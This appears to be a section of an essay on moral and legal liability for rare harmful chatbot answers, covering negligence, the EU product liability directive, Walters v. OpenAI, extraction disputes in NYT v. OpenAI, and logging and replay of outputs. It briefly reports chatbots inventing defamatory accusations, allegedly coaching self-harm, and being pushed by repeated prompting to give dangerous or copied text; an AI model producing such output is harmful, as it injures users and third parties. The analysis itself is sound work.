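A skeptic can argue that people blame the unlucky developer more only because an injury makes them suspect carelessness, and that they would blame both developers equally if they knew exactly how careful each had been. This is convincing about blame, especially when good test records show how careful each developer was. But Williams's point still holds, because even if both developers are equally to blame, only the unlucky one has a duty to help the three people harmed and apologize to them.

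Luck also matters less as the number of conversations grows. With ten expected injuries, the actual number will be between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time, so the developer can't blame the total on bad luck. Luck mainly determines who gets hurt. But when a release has a 1% chance of causing a single catastrophe, luck determines nearly all of the outcome. Anyone who judged such releases by their outcomes would approve of about 99 in 100 equally reckless developers.

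### What the developer owes the people it exposed

The claim that the developer wronged all million people is harder to defend, since almost all of them came to no harm. If exposing someone to a risk always wronged them, every driver would wrong every pedestrian. Drivers can answer that everyone shares the roads and benefits from them. Users don't impose a similar risk on an AI company, so the company needs another justification, such as benefiting the people exposed and telling them honestly about the danger. If it called the chatbot safe and hid the measured rate, all million people took a risk they didn't know about. Each of them then has a complaint, though the injured have a much more serious one.

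The injured also need compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why. If nobody could reasonably object to the gamble, losing it doesn't seem to create a new complaint. One reply is to make compensation part of the gamble's terms. If each injury costs $100,000, covering all ten costs $1 per conversation. Someone who would gladly pay the extra dollar has reason to reject a release without that cover. This reply works less well for strangers whom the chatbot harms, because they never had a choice of price or product.

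The most defensible answer depends on what the developer did. If every group it could identify stood to benefit in expectation, and it took reasonable precautions and disclosed the rate of harmful answers, it wronged nobody by releasing the chatbot, but it still owes the ten people harmed help and compensation. If it skipped an easy check that would have stopped the harmful answers, it wronged those ten. If it hid the rate, it wronged everyone who relied on its assurances.

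### Care and defects in law

In a negligence case, a court considers how much care the defendant took beforehand. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula in 1947: a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L,

B < P × L.

If each injury costs $100,000 and a second check would prevent nine of the ten, the check is worth up to $900,000. By this formula, a developer that skipped the check was negligent if it would have cost $200,000, but not if it would have cost $5 million. If it would have cost $5 million, the ten injured people would receive nothing under negligence law.

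They usually also have to show that the missing precaution more likely than not made the difference. If the harm rate is p₀ without the precaution and p₁ with it, the share of injuries it would have prevented is

(p₀ − p₁) / p₀.

There is a 90% chance that the second check would have prevented any given victim's injury, so each victim has a strong case. A precaution that cut the rate by 40% would have prevented about four of the ten injuries, but nobody could tell which four. Each victim could show only a 40% chance that the precaution would have prevented their injury, and all ten would lose unless the court treated a lost chance as a loss in itself. A developer could therefore escape liability for about four injuries that its carelessness caused.

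Under strict product liability, a court asks whether the product was defective, however careful its maker was. If one in 100,000 bottles leaves a well-run factory with a flaw and explodes, the maker has to compensate the person it hurts. A randomized chatbot is harder to classify. The exploding bottle differed from the others, but the same model produced both the good answers and the harmful one. If a court treats each answer as the product, the harmful one resembles the flawed bottle. If it treats the whole model as the product, it has to decide whether a model that gives one harmful answer in 100,000 is safe enough, which again means weighing risks against precautions.

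### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. The new definition of a product includes software. According to DataGuidance's *EU: Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*, the directive's introduction treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

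The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used professionally. It therefore covers injury from a dangerous dose, but not a coding agent's destruction of a company's backups or a false accusation that only damages someone's reputation, although other laws may apply to those.

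A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect, or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. The legal text doesn't settle whether people have a right to expect that a medical chatbot will never recommend a fatal dose, or only that it will do so very rarely. A company's terms of use can't exclude its liability to an injured person.

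The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several presumptions help:

- A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use.
- Once someone has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
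- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. One of the ten injured people might show a log in which the chatbot multiplied the correct dose by ten, and argue that this was an obvious malfunction. The company might cite its test results and reply that a rate of one in 100,000 is as safe as anyone can expect. The injured person seems to have the better argument, since few people who ask for a dose expect a small chance of a fatal one. However, no court has yet applied the new rules.

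One of the main defenses against liability is for a company to prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer that measured the failure rate before release can hardly claim this. Skipping the measurement wouldn't help either, because the defense depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether the company tried.

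The directive also lets a court reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, which might apply to a user who needed 400 attempts to get a dangerous answer and then acted on it. But if that user injures somebody else, the user's part in the harm doesn't reduce the company's liability to the victim for a defective product.

### Walters v. OpenAI

An American court has considered whether it is negligent to release a chatbot known to make mistakes. The case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, arose after ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. The accusation was false. According to the ABA Journal, the journalist had repeatedly asked for a summary of the lawsuit.

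On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in Walters's defamation lawsuit, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) described as apparently the first of its kind. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) lists three independent grounds for the ruling: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken ChatGPT's output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had not shown any damages.

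Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew that the system would invent things. The judge replied that this would make a developer liable "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors", which would be strict liability rather than negligence. Eric Goldman's blog quotes the passage in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

The ruling supports the view that knowing a system's error rate doesn't by itself make a developer careless. But it is one state trial court's defamation decision, and Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done. The journalist had also seen warnings about errors and found within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. A patient who trusts a dose might have no chance to check it. According to Eric Goldman's blog, comparing OpenAI with industry practice also favors OpenAI, which largely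 sets that practice.

### How many attempts produced the copied text

In *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, the two sides disagree about how easily ChatGPT reproduces newspaper articles. OpenAI said in a February 2024 motion that the newspaper's examples took "tens of thousands of attempts" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit*, 2024). The newspaper replied that prompting ChatGPT with the opening words or sentences of its articles was enough (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts*, 2024).

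These accounts suggest very different systems. If a copied passage appears once in 20,000 attempts, ordinary users will almost never see one, but if it appears almost every time someone pastes in an article's first sentence, anyone who knows the trick can get one. A court would need a log of every attempt, including the failures, to choose between the accounts, because a collection of successful examples fits both.

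OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September, reports that the company's expert later found 24 verbatim copies in a sample of 20 million real ChatGPT conversations, or 1.2 per million. Most of those conversations probably did not involve newspaper articles. If one in 10,000 had asked for an article's text, and those requests produced all 24 copies, the rate among them would be 1.2%.

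The publishers' experts tried to force the models to copy. OpenAI says the experts used more than 250 million prompts and got partial copies of less than 2.6% of the works tested. That figure is the share of works that a determined tester can partly extract, while OpenAI's own figure is how often copying happens in ordinary use, so both could be accurate.

The rate also depends heavily on what counts as copying. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* that 59,545 of 8.2 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot shared at least 16 words with the publishers' news content, but only 24 responses met a stricter test.

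Much of the dispute has been over the records. In January 2026, a judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over all 20 million conversations, according to the National Law Review (2026). OpenAI had wanted to provide only those involving the plaintiffs' works, but the publishers could not have used these to check the rate across all use. A magistrate judge later ordered the company to produce 88 million more outputs from before it introduced a filter against copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

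In July, the publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample at all. The New York Times argues in *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI broke court orders and failed to preserve output logs. OpenAI used the sample again in an October brief (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main arguments (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

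### What the company told the public

On October 14, 2026, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others. They also say that these harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). California filed its own suit in November, according to Scripps News's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

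OpenAI responded that it has built strong protections for young people and that "no system can be perfect". The second point is true of any chatbot, but it doesn't answer the charge of deception. The eight states are suing under consumer protection laws, so what the company told the public matters as much as how often the chatbot failed. A developer that had published its failure rate of one in 100,000 could cite that disclosure in its defense. If it had instead advertised thorough testing while its own figures were much worse than the advertising implied, it would be vulnerable to the charge even if each injury came by chance.

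### Records that make a chance harm answerable

Neither the company nor the injured person can explain a harmful draw without records from before and after the release.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Model version, filters, and any policy or model that a router picked | Which system gave the answer, and whether it had a known fault |
| Temperature, truncation and reasoning level | Whether the system ran with the settings that the developer tested |
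| Seed, software version and type of chip | Whether an engineer can reproduce the exact answer |
| Full context, including system prompt, earlier messages, files and tool results | What the model was responding to, and how many times the user had tried |
| Harm rate known at release, with the tests behind it | What the developer foresaw, and for whom |
| Precautions considered, with their costs and expected effects | Whether the developer took reasonable care |

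An excerpt from a conversation can be misleading. In Walters's case, OpenAI objected that he had cited only part of the transcript. A complete transcript can show the warnings a user saw, the replies that led up to the harmful answer and the number of earlier refusals.

Companies also need to keep their records for years. Under the EU directive, people have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days will often have none left when a claim arrives. Deleting them may not protect the company. The directive requires it to disclose only the evidence it has, but missing logs could make the claimant's task excessively difficult and so help to trigger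 a presumption against the company.

A ten-year archive of medical conversations would be dangerous if it leaked. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* calls the demand for 20 million conversations an invasion of its users' privacy. A developer could keep technical records for every conversation but store the full text only when a user reports a harm or a monitor flags one. For other conversations, the developer could keep only a hash of the text and let the user download the full copy. If the user later produced a copy with the same hash, a court could be confident that nobody had altered it. A user who lost the copy would lose this protection, so the download should be automatic for high-risk subjects such as medicine doses.

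### What a replay can prove

With these records, an engineer can rerun the harmful request. If the software does its calculations in a fixed order, the same seed should produce the same text. A match is strong evidence that the log is genuine and that the system produced the answer. If the texts differ, the user didn't necessarily forge anything, because the rounding differences described earlier can also change an answer.

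An exact replay doesn't show how likely the harm was. A seed that led to a harmful answer will do so every time, even if only one seed in a million leads to harm. To estimate the probability, the engineer has to send the same request many times with new seeds. The estimate should exclude the original answer, since the investigators chose this request because of it.

Suppose the engineer draws 10,000 new answers to the request that injured one of the ten. If 9,700 are harmful, the injured person wasn't unlucky, because almost anyone who sent that request would have received a dangerous answer. If 100 are harmful, the risk was about 1%. That is compatible with an average risk of one in 100,000 across all requests, but this person faced 1,000 times that average. If none are harmful, the rule of three puts the risk below about 0.03%, which doesn't show that it was as low as the average.

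New draws can also help decide whether a missing precaution made a difference. If 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful without a filter and eight get through with it, the filter would have prevented about 92% of such harms. Replaying only the original seed can be misleading when the precaution, such as a lower temperature, changes how the model generates text. The same random numbers then select different tokens, so one safe answer might just be luck.

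Medical records and witnesses have to show whether the person followed the advice and whether they would have been hurt anyway, because a replay can't. A replay also can't show what the developer knew at release, so the developer should date its test report and preserve it unchanged. The developer also has to keep the old model's weights and software for as long as people can sue, even after withdrawing the model. An independent expert should be able to run the tests, as the publishers' experts did on OpenAI's non-public models.
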